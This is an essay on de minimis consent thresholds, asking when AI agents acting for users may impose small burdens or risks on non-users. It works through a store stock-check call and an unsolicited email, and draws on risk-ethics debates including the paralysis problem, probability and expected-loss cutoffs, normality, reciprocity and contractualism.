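# De minimis thresholds: when AI agents may affect people without their consent

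## What it means to affect a stranger below a consent threshold

A de minimis threshold is a level below which an effect on another person counts as too small to need that person's consent. People rely on something like it whenever they ask a passer-by for the time or squeeze past someone in a theatre row, but they rarely have to say where it lies. When software acts on people's behalf, somebody has to decide in advance what it may do to people who never agreed to deal with it. The phrase "de minimis" comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, which Lehman and Phelps, in *De Minimis*, translate as "the law cares not for small things". Courts cite it when they decline to deal with a trifle, as the Illinois judges did in 1864, in *Fisher v. Haggerty*, over $1.65 in pay.

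Suppose a user asks an AI agent whether a small shop nearby has a particular kettle in stock, and the agent phones the shop. The call saves the user ten minutes and takes two minutes of the shopkeeper's time. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through a series of actions in the world with little step-by-step human direction. Its operator is the person or company that runs it and sets what it may do. The shopkeeper is a non-user, meaning that the agent's action affects her although she neither runs the agent nor gave it the task.

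The minutes are invented, but such calls exist. *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025) announced a Google feature that phones nearby stores in the United States to ask about stock, price and promotions. It presented the feature as a gain for both sides, since users save time and merchants get visitors. The user only has to search for a product "near me", answer a few questions, choose text or email and wait for a summary (Google, 2025). Someone in the shop has to pick up the phone, listen, and perhaps walk over to the shelf.

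In a different case, the user is thinking of moving to another town, and the agent emails a woman who lives there to ask what the schools are like. It found her address on an old conference page, and she has no reason to expect the message. Reading and deleting it takes her twenty seconds, a sixth of the time the shopkeeper spent on the call, yet the email seems harder to defend. A shop has a telephone partly so that people can ask what it sells. The woman has done nothing comparable to invite the email, so anyone defending it can only argue that the imposition is small.

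Both women are easy to overlook when we think of agents as a matter between a user and a machine. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) traces this habit to computer science, which considers only the agent and the programmer or user who gives it an objective. Agency law, which covers people who act for others, also includes a third party. That third party is typically someone who does business with the agent, which fits the shopkeeper better than the woman with the email. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of thirty experts, raises the case of bystanders who never interacted with an agent and asks whose consent governs what it does to them.

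The shopkeeper's two minutes are an inconvenience, a small loss of time, attention or comfort that actually occurs. A risk imposition is an act that makes harm to someone else more likely. If the agent asks the shop to hold its last kettle until the evening, for example, it creates a chance that the user never comes and the shop loses a sale. Here, "small imposition" covers both slight inconveniences and slight risks. The two may well need different treatment, because an inconvenience is certain and a risk usually leads to no harm.

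### Consent given, consent implied, consent not needed

Consent removes only the objection of the person who gives it. *Consent and Normativity* states the nearly universal view that B may not do something before A validly consents to it, and may do it afterwards. That view needs a small correction when the act also affects someone else. If the shopkeeper is happy to chat with the agent while a customer waits at the till, her agreement does not remove the customer's objection to losing two minutes.

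Someone who wants to justify the stock call can make three quite different claims about consent.

The plainest form of consent is actual agreement, where the shopkeeper ticked a box or said yes when asked. Requiring this for the call is circular, because an agent that must ask before taking two minutes of her time will spend some of that time asking. A register where shops sign up in advance would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't help the woman with the email, who cannot sign up in advance for a message she doesn't know is coming.

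A second defence appeals to implied consent, which is expressed through conduct rather than words. *Permissive consent* holds that a wide range of behaviour can give consent, and printing a phone number on a shop door seems to be an example. But it is hard to say what the shopkeeper has agreed to. She invites questions from people who might buy something. It is less obvious that she also invites a machine to ask on their behalf. Google tells businesses that it monitors and records its automated calls, and few people have that in mind when they put up a number. A business can stop the calls by saying so on the phone or by changing a setting. That helps, but a shopkeeper who has never found the setting has not agreed to anything by leaving it alone.

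The remaining claim is that no consent is needed, whether given or implied. People make this claim about large effects as well as small ones. *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* gives the examples of a driver who causes a moment of alarm by cutting in too sharply and a lover who falls out of love, and observes that people ordinarily think only some such setbacks concern justice. The lover's departure can change the other person's life, but no one thinks it requires that person's permission. A de minimis threshold rests on a narrower version of the claim, that consent is unnecessary *because* the effect is so small.

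These defences are easy to confuse, and a refusal helps tell them apart. If the shopkeeper tells the agent, "Please don't call again," she ends any implied consent. But if the two minutes never needed consent, her refusal should make no difference, just as a householder cannot forbid people to walk past the window. Most people would probably think the agent should stop. So either the first call relied on implied consent, or ignoring an explicit refusal is a further wrong that a count of minutes leaves out. Anyone who defends a pure threshold has to take the second view, so the threshold covers only people who have not objected.

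*Risk Ethics* explains that requiring actual consent would let each member of society veto anything someone else does that exposes them to risk, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. The same encyclopedia entry mentions hypothetical consent, the agreement that people would give in some ideal situation. That is an argument about which principles are fair, and it doesn't mean that the shopkeeper has actually agreed to anything.

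Applying a threshold also differs from weighing losses against gains. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) applies the economists' term "externality" to the effects of AI systems on people other than their operators, and argues that the aim is to take these effects properly into account, not necessarily to reduce them to zero. On that approach the stock call is acceptable because the ten minutes it saves the user outweigh the two minutes the shopkeeper loses, and it would still be acceptable if she lost nine. Under a de minimis threshold, the answer depends only on whether the shopkeeper's loss is small enough, however much the user gains.

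### No wrong, or a wrong too slight to matter

"Below the threshold" can mean that an act wrongs nobody, or that it wrongs the non-user so slightly that nobody need bother about it. Writers on the subject do not always distinguish these meanings. Under either one, the agent may call the shopkeeper without asking, but they have different implications for what anyone owes the shopkeeper afterwards.

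Fornaroli (2025), in *The Moral Magic Problem in Theories of Rights*, defines wronging someone as doing something to them that requires a remedy from you, such as an apology. If the stock call wrongs nobody, saying "sorry to bother you" is good manners, but the shopkeeper has no claim to hear it. If the call wrongs her slightly, she is owed an apology and perhaps compensation. At fifteen dollars an hour, two minutes of her time come to fifty cents. If compensation is due, she is owed that amount even though it would be silly to collect it.

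The Illinois case is of this second kind. The court said the evidence clearly showed that the employer had promised to pay for the extra hours, and two juries had found for the worker. The judges thought the amount in dispute was too small to justify going through the testimony again, but they never suggested that so small a sum could not be owed. Criminal law can draw a similar distinction, which Duff (2023) examines in *'De Minimis' and the Structure of the Criminal Trial* as the difference between dismissing a case and acquitting the defendant.

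Fornaroli's own argument gives some support to the view that trivial effects wrong nobody. Many theorists believe that rights protect interests, and many also believe that violating a right always wrongs its holder. But plenty of rights protect morally trivial interests, so together these beliefs imply that frustrating a trivial interest can wrong a person. Fornaroli finds this puzzling and doubts that interests can explain it. However, he uses "trivial" in a special sense. His main example involves a large sum: a rich state gives every citizen enough money at eighteen to live in comfort. The citizens' interest in the money is trivial because a society would not be morally at fault for failing to protect it.

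That test gives no stable answer in the shop case, because which interest the call frustrates depends on how we describe the call. A society seems perfectly decent if shopkeepers have no right against brief questions about stock, but not if nobody has any protected say over their own time and attention. We can't determine which interest is at stake from the length of the call.

Fornaroli takes an opposing point from Frances Kamm. Judith Thomson had distinguished *infringing* a right (breaching it with justification) from *violating* it. Kamm replied that if she lies to one person to save another's life, she only infringes the first person's right but still wrongs him. If an act can wrong someone even when it saves a life, why would it stop wronging him because it took only two minutes of his time? The likely answer is that Kamm starts from a right that everyone grants, the right not to be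 lied to, whereas the existence of a right against two-minute phone calls is in dispute.

Theorists of risk face the same choice. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* compares setting a threshold below which a risk violates no right with requiring compensation for every infringement, however slight. It concludes that both have serious practical problems.

Fornaroli's account of wronging suggests that the size of a burden doesn't settle whether it wrongs someone. On his view, we wrong people when we act with inadequate concern for them, and one sign of this is that we could have burdened them less without unreasonable difficulty for ourselves. Suppose the shop lists its stock online and the agent phones anyway, because the operator found calls easier to build. The shopkeeper loses the same two minutes, but now the call looks like disregard, and she might fairly expect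 an apology. If the agent had no less burdensome way to find out, the call seems to wrong nobody, though it is harder to be confident about the email.

If small effects wrong nobody, an agent that phones a stranger can hang up and do nothing more, but if they are slight wrongs, the stranger needs to know who called and where to complain. A duty to apologise is of little use to a shopkeeper who cannot find out whose agent it was. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, audited 63 research papers and other public documents, most of them about AI agents, and found effects on third parties clearly visible in 30. Only one clearly showed a way for a person to challenge an action and get a review, and it was a work on contestable AI in general. One main coder did the classifying, and public documents need not mention every safeguard, so the figures are better evidence of what developers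 and researchers write down than of what their systems do.

### What a usable threshold has to specify

Anyone who wants to give an agent a threshold has four things to fix:

1. what to measure;
2. how much of it to allow;
3. over which acts to count it;
4. who judges.

Minutes are a natural measure for the stock call, but they don't capture every effect on the shopkeeper. An agent that slipped into her private inventory system and read the stock level would take none of her time, yet acting without her consent would be much harder to justify than if it had phoned. Minutes also leave out the recording of her voice. For risks, *Risk Ethics* gives two standard definitions: the probability of a harm, and that probability multiplied by the harm's magnitude. A one-in-a-million chance of breaking a thousand-dollar vase and a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a one-dollar cup have the same product,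 a tenth of a cent. But a limit on probability alone could allow the risk to the vase and forbid the risk to the cup.

The threshold is hard to set because the same amount affects people differently depending on their circumstances. Taking two minutes of a shopkeeper's time matters little on a slow Tuesday, but it may lose the shop a sale on the last Saturday before Christmas, when only one person is behind the counter.

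The size of the effect also depends on what counts as one act. Google advertises that it can contact multiple businesses at once, so a single request can set off several calls. If each call takes two minutes, a request to ten shops uses twenty minutes of other people's time to save the user ten. One shop may also get calls on behalf of many users about the same toy. Google says it avoids calling late at night or early in the morning and limits the number of calls for the same information, so it evidently counts calls across users in some way, though its help page gives no figure.

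In *Of the Influence of Time and Place in Matters of Legislation*, Bentham complained that English equity courts refused claims of up to ten pounds as trifles, when ten pounds would keep a family for half a year. The sum was called small by people who did not need it. An agent's user is in a similar position, and asking the user for permission before each call would not help, because the user cannot consent on the shopkeeper's behalf. The shopkeeper knows best how much the interruption disrupts her work, but she can only say so once it has begun. Legal bodies usually have an easier task because they judge after the event, when there is evidence about whether harm occurred. Under the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report 34 De Minimis Defense*, for example, a factfinder weighs a list of factors, and any others the court thinks appropriate, to decide whether a harm was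 too trivial to deserve a conviction. The agent has to decide before it calls, knowing little more about the shop than its number and opening hours.

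## Why not every imposed risk can need consent, and how a numerical cutoff would work

Unlike the shopkeeper, who knows she has lost two minutes, most people who bear a small risk never find out. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) imagines a man making toast. Smith puts the chance that the toaster will start a fire that kills the man's neighbour on the order of one in billions. The neighbour could die in a fire anyway, so the man imposes only the extra risk from making toast. On nearly every morning there is no fire and the neighbour notices nothing. Philosophers call this a pure risk imposition, meaning that the harm does not occur and the exposed person suffers no fear or disruption.

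Nobody thinks the man needs to ask his neighbour's permission, but some risks must need consent even when no harm results. Suppose someone loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger, but the chamber is empty. The sleeper is unharmed and never finds out. Smith argues that this still has the marks of a rights infringement, since a bystander could rightly have used force to prevent it and no amount of pleasure could justify it. The natural explanation is that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, as well as a right not to be harmed by them. McCarthy (1997) calls this claim the Risk Thesis and defends it in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*.

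### How a right against risk leads to paralysis

The American philosopher Robert Nozick saw that such a right would be hard to contain. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked how slight a probability of a rights-violating harm can be and still violate rights. If any probability at all is enough, the paralysis problem follows in a few steps:

1. Everyone has a right that other people not impose any risk of harm on them without their consent.
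2. Nobody may ever infringe a right, however good the reason.
3. Almost everything people do imposes some risk of harm on someone.
4. Nobody can get consent from everyone whom their actions put at risk.
5. So almost everything people do is impermissible.

The conclusion is absurd, so at least one of the premises must be false. The third is hard to dispute, and Smith cites many writers who make the same observation, including Judith Thomson and, in a survey of the field, Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff. McCarthy defends the fourth on the grounds that it is often hard to know who will bear a risk and that many activities impose very small risks on very large numbers of people. Most of the debate therefore concerns the first two premises.

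McCarthy rejects the claim that infringing a right is always wrong. Suppose you are away on holiday, and I will die without a little of a drug that you own. You have a right that I not take it, but I may take it, and afterwards I owe you for what I took. I may not take it if it would only give me a little pleasure, or if you need it to stay alive. Building on Thomson's work, McCarthy concludes that infringing a right is permissible when the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder.

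On this view, making toast infringes the neighbour's right, but the burden is so slight that the benefit of breakfast justifies it. Speeding needs a stronger reason, such as getting a critically injured passenger to hospital. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation without their consent is so serious that normally no benefit would justify it, except in cases such as self-defence.

McCarthy's account uses a sliding scale rather than a de minimis threshold, and it also treats consent differently than a threshold would. He thinks that even a person with a good enough reason should ask first, though she doesn't need a yes, unless asking would be unduly onerous. So the man may make his toast without asking partly because asking all the neighbours would be far too much trouble. The duty to ask therefore depends on how much effort asking takes, and an agent's user can ask with almost none,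 because software can message a whole street in a second. Presumably we should also count the burden on the people who have to read the messages. Otherwise, the account would require the agent to message the whole street about toast.

Smith also raises what he calls the "cheapening of rights" problem. If the man's slight preference for toast over untoasted bread can outweigh his neighbour's right, then the right counts for very little. McCarthy anticipates this objection and suspects that our discomfort with trivial infringements is left over from the mistaken idea that rights are absolute. He also thinks people take small risks to large numbers of people too lightly. Both philosophers would let the man make toast, but they disagree about whether he infringes a right by doing so, which affects what he might owe his neighbour.

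### A right against high risks only

A threshold narrows the first premise instead. In Smith's formulation, we have a right that others not perform actions whose risk of harm to us exceeds some level *t*. Below *t* we have no such right, so others don't need our consent. According to McCarthy, Thomson suggested this version in *The Realm of Rights* and then rejected it.

*Rights Against High-Level Risk Impositions* (Song 2019) defends a right of this kind, which an act infringes if it imposes a high risk of harm but not if it imposes a low one. Consent, the prevention of disaster, or reciprocity can still justify imposing a high risk. Consent is therefore relevant only above the threshold, which is how a de minimis threshold is supposed to work. Smith sets the threshold, *t*, at one in five hundred thousand for the sake of argument. At that figure, the toast needs no justification, but ordinary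 Russian roulette, with a risk of one in six, does.

Sune Holm doubts that a threshold solves the paralysis problem, partly because other rights have no such minimum. Someone who steals a hairpin, for example, still infringes the owner's property right. A defender of the threshold could reply that a right against all risk, unlike a right against all theft, would stop people from getting on with their lives. But that only explains why we would want a threshold, not where to put it. Holm concludes that the paralysis problem appears fatal to a right against risk unless someone can adequately explain where the threshold should be.

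McCarthy also finds it far from obvious where the cutoff should go, but he doesn't press the point because his own theory leaves a lot to intuition too. His more serious objection is that a cutoff is unnecessary. If trivial risks need only trivial reasons to justify them, we can already explain why people may make toast and drive past each other's houses.

One answer is that the sliding scale is hard to apply, because the person imposing the risk has to judge how much good their own action does, and people tend to overestimate that. With a fixed cutoff, they need to estimate only the risk. But this argument is about how to apply morality, so McCarthy could accept it without agreeing that small risks infringe no rights.

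Adding more revolvers raises a different difficulty. Suppose someone puts one bullet into one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. The chance of killing him is 1 in 600,000, which is under Smith's illustrative cutoff. With enough revolvers, the risk would be lower than the risk from the toaster. Yet Smith thinks a bystander could still use force to stop the shooter, and no one could justify the act by saying they enjoyed it.

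McCarthy, who discusses a similar case with a million chambers, suggests that the difference may lie in intention. The shooter means to impose a risk, while someone making toast merely foresees one. Smith replies with the case of a man with a broken toaster who agrees to play the many-revolver game on his neighbour in return for toast from a third party. The man wants only the toast and may even regret the risk, but he has hardly behaved better than someone who wanted to impose it. Smith's own solution depends on whether the harm would be a normal outcome of the act. Whatever the right explanation, being below the cutoff can't be enough to make an act acceptable. A defender of the cutoff can claim at most that a small risk needs no consent if nothing else is wrong with imposing it.

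The cutoff also gives strange results when one act exposes many people, because it limits the risk to each person without counting how many people bear it. McCarthy describes a man who wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour bears a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each bear a 1 in 1,000,000 risk. A cutoff between these risks forbids the pond and allows the river. But the expected number of deaths is one for the river, 100,000 times as many as for the pond, and if the risks are independent, the chance that somebody dies is about 63 percent. McCarthy doesn't treat the case as decisive, because he admits that nobody has a settled theory of how rights add up across people.

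### Probability, expected loss, or a cap on severity

So far *t* has been a probability of death or serious injury. A cutoff that also covers a broken vase, a lost sale or a phone call must include a way to compare different kinds of loss.

The usual method is to multiply the size of a harm by its probability, as with the vase and the cup. On McCarthy's version, a risk makes someone prospectively as badly off as a smaller but certain harm would. If we measure harm in minutes of life, we can put a risk of death on the same scale as the shopkeeper's phone call.

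Someone with 40 years left to live has about 21 million minutes, so a one-in-a-million chance of death is an expected loss of about 21 minutes. The table shows the same illustrative calculation for the toast, with an assumed risk of one in a billion, and for McCarthy's example of driving past someone at a one-in-ten-million risk of death.

| Imposition | Probability of the loss | Worst outcome | Expected loss |
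|---|---|---|---|
| Toast made next door | one in a billion | death | 1.3 seconds |
| Car driving past | one in ten million | death | 2.1 minutes |
| One-in-a-million risk of death | one in a million | death | 21 minutes |
| Stock call to a shop | certain | two lost minutes | 2 minutes |

The phone call is a million times as likely to cause someone a loss as the one-in-a-million risk of death, so a cutoff of one in five hundred thousand, applied to every kind of loss, would allow the risk of death and forbid the call. Nobody intends this. A pure probability cutoff makes sense only for a particular kind of harm, and both McCarthy and Smith restrict "harm" mainly to death and physical injury. But a cutoff restricted in this way doesn't cover inconvenience, which is most of what an agent that phones and emails people will cause.

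Ranking the two by expected loss reverses the order. The risk of death is now about ten times as large as the call, so a limit of five minutes would allow the call and forbid the risk. This seems much more sensible, and it gives inconveniences and risks a common scale. But for someone with ten years left to live, the same one-in-a-million risk is an expected loss of only about five minutes, so a limit of six minutes would, awkwardly, let us impose it on the old but not on the young. Minutes of life may also be the wrong unit, because two annoying minutes on the phone are still part of the shopkeeper's life, while death takes away everything she would have done with the time.

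The table also implies that a risk most people accept can carry a surprisingly large expected loss. McCarthy describes a man who drives in the country every Sunday for pleasure and imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on someone who lives near the road. He says this is clearly permissible, and most people would probably agree. But if the resident has 40 years to live, each drive shortens his life by an expected 21 minutes. Few of us would think it fine to keep a stranger on the phone for 21 minutes every Sunday because we enjoyed the conversation. So either people are too relaxed about driving, or they don't judge small impositions by expected loss, and more readily accept a large expected loss when it's almost certain that no harm will occur.

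A third possibility is to cap the severity of the harm. Under a strict cap, no one may impose any chance of death without consent, while a probability limit applies to lesser harms. This rule allows the call and forbids the one-in-a-million risk of death, which seems right, but it also forbids the toast. The paralysis problem therefore returns, because almost any activity could kill someone.

A workable cap therefore has to be softer, with a much lower permitted probability of death than the expected-loss rule would give. But that probability can't be too low. A limit of one in a hundred million would allow the toast but not the car driving past. In practice, people would probably choose the number by working backwards from the activities they are unwilling to give up.

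Basing the cap on what can be repaired would make it less arbitrary. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes, among other things, that it is wrong to impose a risk of a reparable harm that exceeds what anyone could realistically repair. If an agent asks a shop to hold its last kettle and the user never comes, someone can pay the shop for the lost sale, but nobody can do anything comparable for a neighbour who has died in a fire. This cap would suit many of the things agents do by phone and email, where the likely losses are money and time, but only if somebody is able to make up for those losses. It also doesn't help with the toast example, because a death in a fire can't be repaired.

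### Why one in a million

The best-known cutoff in regulation is one in a million. It entered American rules in the 1970s, when the Food and Drug Administration had to decide how sensitive a test for cancer-causing drug residues in meat should be. The agency first proposed a lifetime cancer risk of one in a hundred million as its benchmark, then settled on one in a million in 1977. Others have since applied the same figure to the risk of dying in a single year, which allows about 70 times as much risk over a 70-year life. The philosophers Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson object to any principle that lets us ignore a risk because it is small enough. They argue that such principles either lead us to ignore things we plainly shouldn't, such as the certain death of a person, or require more information and calculation than ordinary people can manage. For example, if a device will kill exactly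 one of two million people at random, each person's risk is one in two million, so we would ignore the death if we ignored every risk below one in a million.

A related problem is that whether a risk falls below the cutoff can depend on how we divide it up. Suppose the chance of a fatal toaster fire were 1.5 in a million, which is above the cutoff. If we treat fires from crumbs and fires from faulty wiring as separate risks of 0.75 in a million each, both fall below it. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities seriously damages our ability to make rational decisions.

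*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out, however, that human cognitive limits are severe, so people have to treat many uncertain matters as settled to have a manageable picture of the world. That is a good excuse for someone making everyday decisions, but a weaker one for a company that has months to think about a rule for its software.

These objections are also weaker against a threshold for consent than against a threshold for attention. Even if the man doesn't need his neighbour's consent, he should still consider the risk and clean the crumbs out of his toaster. Under a consent threshold that left all the ordinary duties of care in place, the death in the lottery would still have to be taken into account, but someone could run the lottery without asking anybody unless another rule forbade it.

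### Knowing which side of the line an act is on

All of these numbers are stipulated, as they usually are when philosophers write about risk. James Lenman, for instance, compares a country driver who imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death with a hobbyist whose kitchen explosions impose a one-in-ten risk. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, thinks this habit hides a serious problem, which is that a moral rule based on the size of the risk a person imposes is of little use if that person can't find out how large the risk is.

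Her main example is the owner of a Pit Bull called Faustus. The owner wants to know the chance of an accident on an hour's walk. She divides the national figure for dog-related accidents by an estimate of the hours people spend walking dogs, and gets about 1.4 accidents per million hours. But her case is unusual. Faustus's breed has a dangerous reputation and he lives in a crowded area, which should raise the risk. He is also good-natured and nearly always on a leash, and she is an experienced owner, which should lower it.

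She could look for better evidence on each of these factors, but this would take a lot of time and statistical skill, and she would have to do it for every risky thing she does. She could also use the national figure, even though it ignores much of what matters about her and her dog. Or she could guess. In Burri's illustration, she multiplies the national figure by ten for the breed and by two for the crowds, then divides by five for her experience, by two for the dog's temperament, and by two for the leash. These guesses cancel out, leaving her with the national average. If the breed really multiplies the risk by a thousand, which Burri mentions as a possibility, the answer should have been about one accident in 7,300 hours.

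Burri takes the relevant probability to be the degree of belief that a conscientious and statistically well-versed reasoner would have, given the available evidence. She argues that, lack of time aside, such a reasoner will often decline to give a number, because she will usually think that more factors matter than the data allow her to quantify. If permissibility depends on the number, it will often be indeterminate whether someone may walk their dog, which is hard to believe of something so mundane. Burri objects to imagining a reasoner who collects the missing data, because this asks ordinary people to match someone with abilities far beyond theirs.

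The best reply is that applying a cutoff only requires knowing that the risk is below it, and Burri accepts that this is sometimes possible. Her example is Lisa, an experienced handler who lives in the countryside and always keeps her friendly Labrador on a leash. Everything relevant about Lisa makes her safer than average, so if the national average risk is acceptable, hers is too. The same reasoning fails for Faustus because some of his risk factors raise his risk and others lower it.

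We can take this reply further than Burri does, because a large enough margin works even with mixed factors. If the risk from the toaster is one in a billion and the cutoff is one in five hundred thousand, the man can be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still be under the cutoff. The owner of Faustus has no such margin if the cutoff for dog accidents is near one in a million. Burri's objection is therefore strong only near the cutoff. A threshold is still usable for many everyday risks, though it can't settle the cases where people are most likely to want an answer.

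An operator that runs the same agent many times has another advantage over a dog owner, because it can keep records. If its agents ask ten thousand shops to hold an item, it can find out how often the user fails to appear, but the agent can't tell from that average whether a particular shop is about to lose a sale. Inconvenience is easier to assess in one respect, since a call certainly takes some time and the operator can measure how long.

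Burri proposes using statistics to set rules for a whole activity and then having individuals follow them. Leash laws, for example, are defensible if the data show that society-wide risks stay low when owners generally obey them, and that no less restrictive rules would work as well. Individuals may depart from such a rule when its purpose clearly doesn't apply to them, as when a retired police dog handler skips a compulsory beginners' course. They may also need to do more than the rule requires, since an inexperienced owner may be unable to hold an aggressive dog even on a leash.

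She offers this only for activities that law and convention already regulate in a defensible way. A dog owner can defer to rules developed over a long time. A company whose software asks strangers to hold kettles has far fewer such rules, so it may have to choose the numbers itself, even though the people at risk are not its customers.

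## Tests that do not depend on size: normality, reciprocity, justification and compensation

A company without good numbers could look for a test that doesn't need them. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several, mostly for drivers, pilots and neighbours. An ordinary driver is a good test case, because nearly everyone thinks she needs no permission from the people she passes, even though driving kills some people. None of these writers discusses an AI agent that phones a shop about a kettle, so the verdicts on that call are inferences from their tests.

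### Harm that would need no explanation

Smith thinks probability is the wrong measure in cases like the many-revolver game. However many revolvers there are, the bullet has to be in some chamber, and if it is in the one that fires, the sleeper's death needs no further explanation. If a neighbour died because a man made toast, we would want to know how the fire started, how it spread, and why the man failed to put it out or raise the alarm. Death is therefore a normal outcome of the game but a highly abnormal outcome of making toast. An outcome can be normal in this sense and still be improbable. Any particular set of winning lottery numbers is very unlikely, but no set needs more explanation than another.

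To make this exact, Smith ranks the ways the world might go, with rank zero for the most normal, one for the next most normal, and so on. The abnormality of a harm, given an act, is the rank of the most normal worlds in which the act causes the harm, minus the rank of the most normal worlds in which the person does the act. It is zero for the revolver game and might be seven for the toast. He proposes that we have a right that others not act in ways that put the abnormality of harm to us below some threshold *t*. This test still has a cutoff, but adding revolvers to the game does not make the harm abnormal enough to meet it.

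Under the normality test, ordinary driving, like making toast, seems not to infringe anyone's rights. If an attentive driver kills a pedestrian, we expect an explanation, such as failed brakes, ice, or someone running into the road. If a driver shuts her eyes for ten seconds on a busy street, hitting someone would need no further explanation, so she infringes the rights of the people on that street even if she hits no one.

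A variant of the chemical case raises a problem for the test. Suppose the river is behind a high fence and there are penalties for trespass. Nobody could be harmed without climbing the fence, so harm to each person downstream is abnormal. Harm to *somebody* downstream is then equally abnormal, because any world in which somebody is harmed is a world in which a particular person is. But the probabilities could be the same as before, with a better than even chance that somebody is harmed. The test still implies that pouring the chemical into the river infringes nobody's rights, while pouring it into the pond infringes the neighbour's.

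Smith replies that only a right against every risk, however slight, would make the river always the worse choice, and he thinks such a right is untenable. In his view, anyone who still objects to the river should look for a reason outside individual rights. This is a fair defence of a theory of rights, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to pour. Smith also mentions that people could have both a right against probable harm and a right against normal harm. This might handle some of these cases better, but it again needs a probability cutoff.

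Smith tentatively suggests that the need for an explanation matters morally because it reflects how responsible someone is for the harm. If making toast leads to a fatal fire, the wiring or the gas leak, which the man knew nothing about, is partly to blame, whereas if the revolver goes off, the death is entirely his doing.

A shopkeeper who answers the phone normally loses two minutes. If lost time counts as harm, its abnormality is zero, so the test forbids the shop call, along with asking a passer-by the time. Smith avoids this result by counting only death and physical injury as harm, but then the test doesn't settle whether the call is allowed. Asking the shop to hold a kettle raises the same difficulty. People often change their minds about kettles, so a lost sale would need no special explanation, even if it happened only once in a hundred requests. The test can replace a probability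 cutoff for grave harms, but we first have to decide which harms are grave, and that requires judging their size.

### Risks that run both ways

Another test compares the risks that people impose on each other. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that an injured person has a right to compensation when the risk that injured her was greater in degree and different in order from the risks she imposed on the other party. Two planes flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so neither owner should have to pay for a collision unless someone was negligent. But houses don't endanger planes, so the owner of a plane that crashes into a house should pay. The risks from one family's pets, children and friends roughly offset the risks from another's, whereas someone who keeps a wild animal adds a risk that the neighbours don't return.

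Fletcher's reciprocity rule determines who pays after an accident, and many of the activities it covers are lawful. He discusses a ship's captain who kept his vessel tied to someone else's dock through a two-day storm. In 1910 the Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that putting to sea would have been foolhardy, but it still upheld an award of $500 for the damage to the dock. To get a test for consent, we have to extend the rule to say that people who expose each other to the same risks need not ask each other first.

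Ordinary drivers pass the reciprocity test with respect to one another, and a negligent driver fails it because she adds more risk than the others do. But Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, points out that reciprocity between drivers leaves out pedestrians and cyclists who don't drive. Sven Ove Hansson proposes more broadly that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that this right gives way to fair exchanges of risk. The risks can be of different kinds. For example, a pedestrian might put up with cars while the drivers put up with her old gas boiler. Steigleder doubts that we can tell whether such exchanges balance. A frail woman who never drives and cooks on an electric ring probably bears far more risk than she imposes.

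Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, argues that the thesis of Fletcher's article fails. On her reading, the unfairness lies in enjoying an activity that endangers others more than they endanger you. A man who keeps an ocelot has this advantage from the day he brings it home, and he loses it when the animal escapes and mauls a child. So the theory supports taxing him for the risk instead of making him pay for the injury. This is a serious problem for an account of tort law, which requires an injury before anyone pays, but much less of one for an account of consent, since people have to ask for consent before anyone knows whether there will be an injury.

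Her example of speeding on California freeways is more troubling for our purposes. If everyone speeds, the risks are reciprocal, although the practice may do more harm than good. Fletcher argues that victims in reciprocal cases are not owed compensation because, by taking similar risks, they have waived some of their own security. That argument applies to a speeder who complains about other speeders, but not to the one careful driver among them. It also makes reciprocity look like a form of implied consent rather than a reason why consent is unnecessary.

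When a person phones a shop, the caller and the shopkeeper each spend two minutes, but when an agent phones for a user, the user spends almost no time and the shopkeeper spends just as much. The email to the woman in another town is similar, because a human stranger would have had to take the time to write it. A call or email can therefore pass the reciprocity test when it comes from a person and fail when it comes from software, even though it takes no more of the recipient's time. Reciprocity might return if recipients sent out agents of their own, but then everyone could be answering everyone else's software, which would repeat the freeway problem.

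Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral rationale for nonreciprocity and argues that two other considerations override it: how far either party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Although he is writing about compensation, these considerations explain the difference between our two women quite well. The shopkeeper may make a sale and can let the phone ring, whereas the woman with the email gains nothing and has no way to avoid it.

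### Rules nobody could reasonably reject

Under the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, a rule must be justifiable to each person it affects. He holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles for the general regulation of behaviour that no one could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains two restrictions on reasonable rejection. First, people may appeal only to reasons tied to a single person's position, so they cannot add up different people's complaints. Second, a person cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening them when every alternative would burden someone else much more. For instance, we may not kill Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because Bob's complaint is much stronger than any one of theirs.

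Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. *Ex ante* contractualists (Endörfer counts Johann Frick as one) judge a rule by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. *Ex post* contractualists judge it by the burdens that people can be expected to bear, even if nobody yet knows who will bear them.

Endörfer's example is air travel. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by falling debris. If every hit is fatal, we should expect ten deaths. If the risks are also independent, the chance that nobody dies is about one in 22,000.

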